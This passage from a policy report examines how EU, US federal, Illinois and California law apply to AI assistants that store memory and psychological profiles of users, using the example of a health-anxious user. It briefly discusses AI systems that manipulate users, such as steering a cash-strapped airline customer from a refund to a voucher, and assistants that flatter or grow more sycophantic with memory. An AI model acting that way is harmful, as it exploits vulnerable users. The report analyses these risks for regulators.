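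An inference can count as health data too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can fall into a special category even if it reveals something sensitive only by inference. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it treated orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy as health data, even though the buyer might have wanted them for someone else. Labeling a note about a user as a guess therefore doesn't exempt a company from the rule.

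This makes the second design more legally sensitive in Europe than it looks, because the law classifies notes by what they reveal, however little interpretation they contain. A note that a user "prefers short answers" is ordinary personal data, but a log of forty questions about a heart flutter reveals health information, just as a formulation does.

Users also have the right to ask for a copy of the notes, have inaccurate data corrected and withdraw consent. The Court has held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data, so Ruth should be able to see a stored hypothesis about herself. Correcting it is harder, because no document disproves the claim that reassurance maintains her fear. Labeling it a hypothesis and letting her add an objection would make the record more accurate without anyone having to decide whether the claim is true.

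Relying on consent is a problem for danger notes, because a suicidal person may refuse. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data to protect someone's life, but if the data is sensitive, the person must be physically or legally unable to consent. If the person can consent but refuses, the company would need another exception, such as a public-interest rule in national or EU law. The supervised design is easier to justify, because a separate exception covers health care by professionals who have a duty of secrecy.

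EU privacy rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The final version of the proposal left the definition of sensitive data unchanged, according to Brandstätter's *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (2025). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

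*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) describes and supports a proposed exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally in AI training. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the member states' changes create "massive loopholes" for AI. On either view, a note that an assistant writes about Ruth's fear for later use is hardly incidental, so the exception should not cover it.

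### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act restricts how a company uses a psychological model of a user more than it restricts building one. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. It also bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

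Both bans apply only if the system has the purpose or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Steering an airline customer who is short of money from a refund to a voucher, as in Jiang and colleagues' example, looks like exploiting an economic situation, but a regulator might not consider a $270 loss significant. The harm might also be too small if an assistant used Ruth's father's heart attack to sell her a heart monitor.

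It is also unclear which psychological vulnerabilities count. A long-term mental impairment can be a disability, so severe health anxiety might qualify. Ordinary loneliness or a recent breakup probably wouldn't, although either could make someone easier to influence. According to the Act's preamble, the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment, so a therapist could still use a formulation openly with a patient.

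The Act also bans inferring emotions at work and in schools, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban concerns biometric data such as faces and voices, so it could apply to an assistant that judged an employee's mood from her voice, but it doesn't cover conclusions drawn from typed messages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 in 2026 for amendments to the Act. One amendment concerns using sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems, which is a different purpose from profiling a user.

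### Where American health privacy law stops

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, most health care providers, and companies that handle patient data for them. Many Americans wrongly assume that it protects any health information they share. If Ruth tells both her doctor and a consumer assistant about the flutter, HIPAA covers the doctor's record but normally not the assistant's note. Under the supervised design, HIPAA would usually cover the note too, because the AI company would be handling it for her provider.

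Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive users about health data, as it did in 2023 against the online therapy company BetterHelp. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, and generally requires consent to collect more than a requested service needs. California's privacy law counts inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see the inferences a business generated itself.

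A company may therefore build any of the first four designs for most American adults if it is honest about it and follows state laws on access, deletion and consent.

### Illinois and AI in therapy

Illinois restricts the supervised design more clearly than the unsupervised ones. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada had already passed a similar ban, according to *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots*.

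Licensed professionals may use AI to prepare and maintain therapy notes, but they may not let it "detect emotions or mental states", make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. On one reading, in the blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025), this rules out any system that tries to infer a patient's mental state from a session transcript. A therapist could apparently write Ruth's formulation herself and use software to file it, but could not use a model to propose one from the transcript. The restriction may not bind a psychiatrist, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

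The Illinois General Assembly also set a useful standard for consent. When a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to support the work, the client must receive a written explanation of the AI's specific purpose and agree to it. Accepting general terms of use is not enough, and the client can withdraw consent later.

A general assistant probably falls outside much of this if its maker doesn't offer it as therapy. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy, though it is uncertain whether a conversation counts as "materials". The definition of therapy includes services that "improve" someone's mental health, so a company that advertised its formulation feature as a way to reduce anxiety would take a considerable risk. A company that called the same feature personalization might take less risk, even though its users would have no therapist either.

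### California and companion chatbots

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It has no rule on memory, but it defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A general assistant could meet that definition, and persistent memory makes this more likely.

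The second law deals with memory directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

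*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to turn off persistent conversational memory by default for users under 18, and only a parent can turn it on. Its definition of this memory excludes preferences and information necessary for the child's safety, so a note about danger could remain when ordinary memory is off. The wording is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can return to stored conversations if the company doesn't use those conversations to build "durable profiles". The law also appears to permit memory by default for this age group if the company has effective safeguards.

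Some uses of a formulation would be unlawful even with a parent's permission. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. They must also try to prevent it from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or from claiming to understand the child through a special relationship. They may not use what a child reveals in a chat to profile the child for advertising.

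The final text of Adam's Law covers excessive praise or flattery, which is only part of harmful agreement. The June draft analyzed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined sycophancy more broadly, to include validating a user's desires mainly to increase engagement. Neither version would clearly cover an assistant that truthfully tells a frightened teenager the same thing every night. The draft would also have required conversations to be deleted within 48 hours by default, but the final law does not.

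The law also requires companies to keep some records for at least three years. A company must preserve the records of conversations that show the risk if it learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of their conversations with the chatbot, or if it has warned a parent of a credible and imminent threat. A danger note might therefore expire in weeks while the company still holds the conversation it was based on. The enacted text lets companies respond to a threat of self-harm by connecting the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting parents, although Lecher reports that they will have to alert parents.

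The children's protections could also affect adults, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply them to everyone. It can change the memory default only for people it knows are adults.

On a plain reading, these laws would treat the five designs as follows.

| Design | European Union | HIPAA | Illinois | California, under 18, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Allowed, though health data within a chat still has protection | Normally doesn't apply | Allowed if the company doesn't offer therapy | The default |
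| Facts and preferences | Explicit consent for anything that reveals health | Normally doesn't apply | Same | Preferences allowed; most other memory needs a parent's permission |
| Danger notes | Explicit consent or another narrow exception | Normally doesn't apply | Same | Allowed if necessary for safety |
| Readable formulation | Explicit consent, with rights to access and correction | Normally doesn't apply | Risky if the company promises better mental health | A parent's permission, and no diagnosis or treatment |
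| Supervised formulation | Possible under the health care exception | Usually applies | AI may keep records but not infer mental states | Same limits, unless the system is a regulated medical device |

None of these laws specifically requires a company to test whether memory makes its assistant more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) suggests asking companies whether they have tested this, and whether longer memory increases engagement or subscriptions. Adam's Law comes closest to requiring such a test, because companies will have to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. A regulator could ask them to include results with memory on and off in that assessment.
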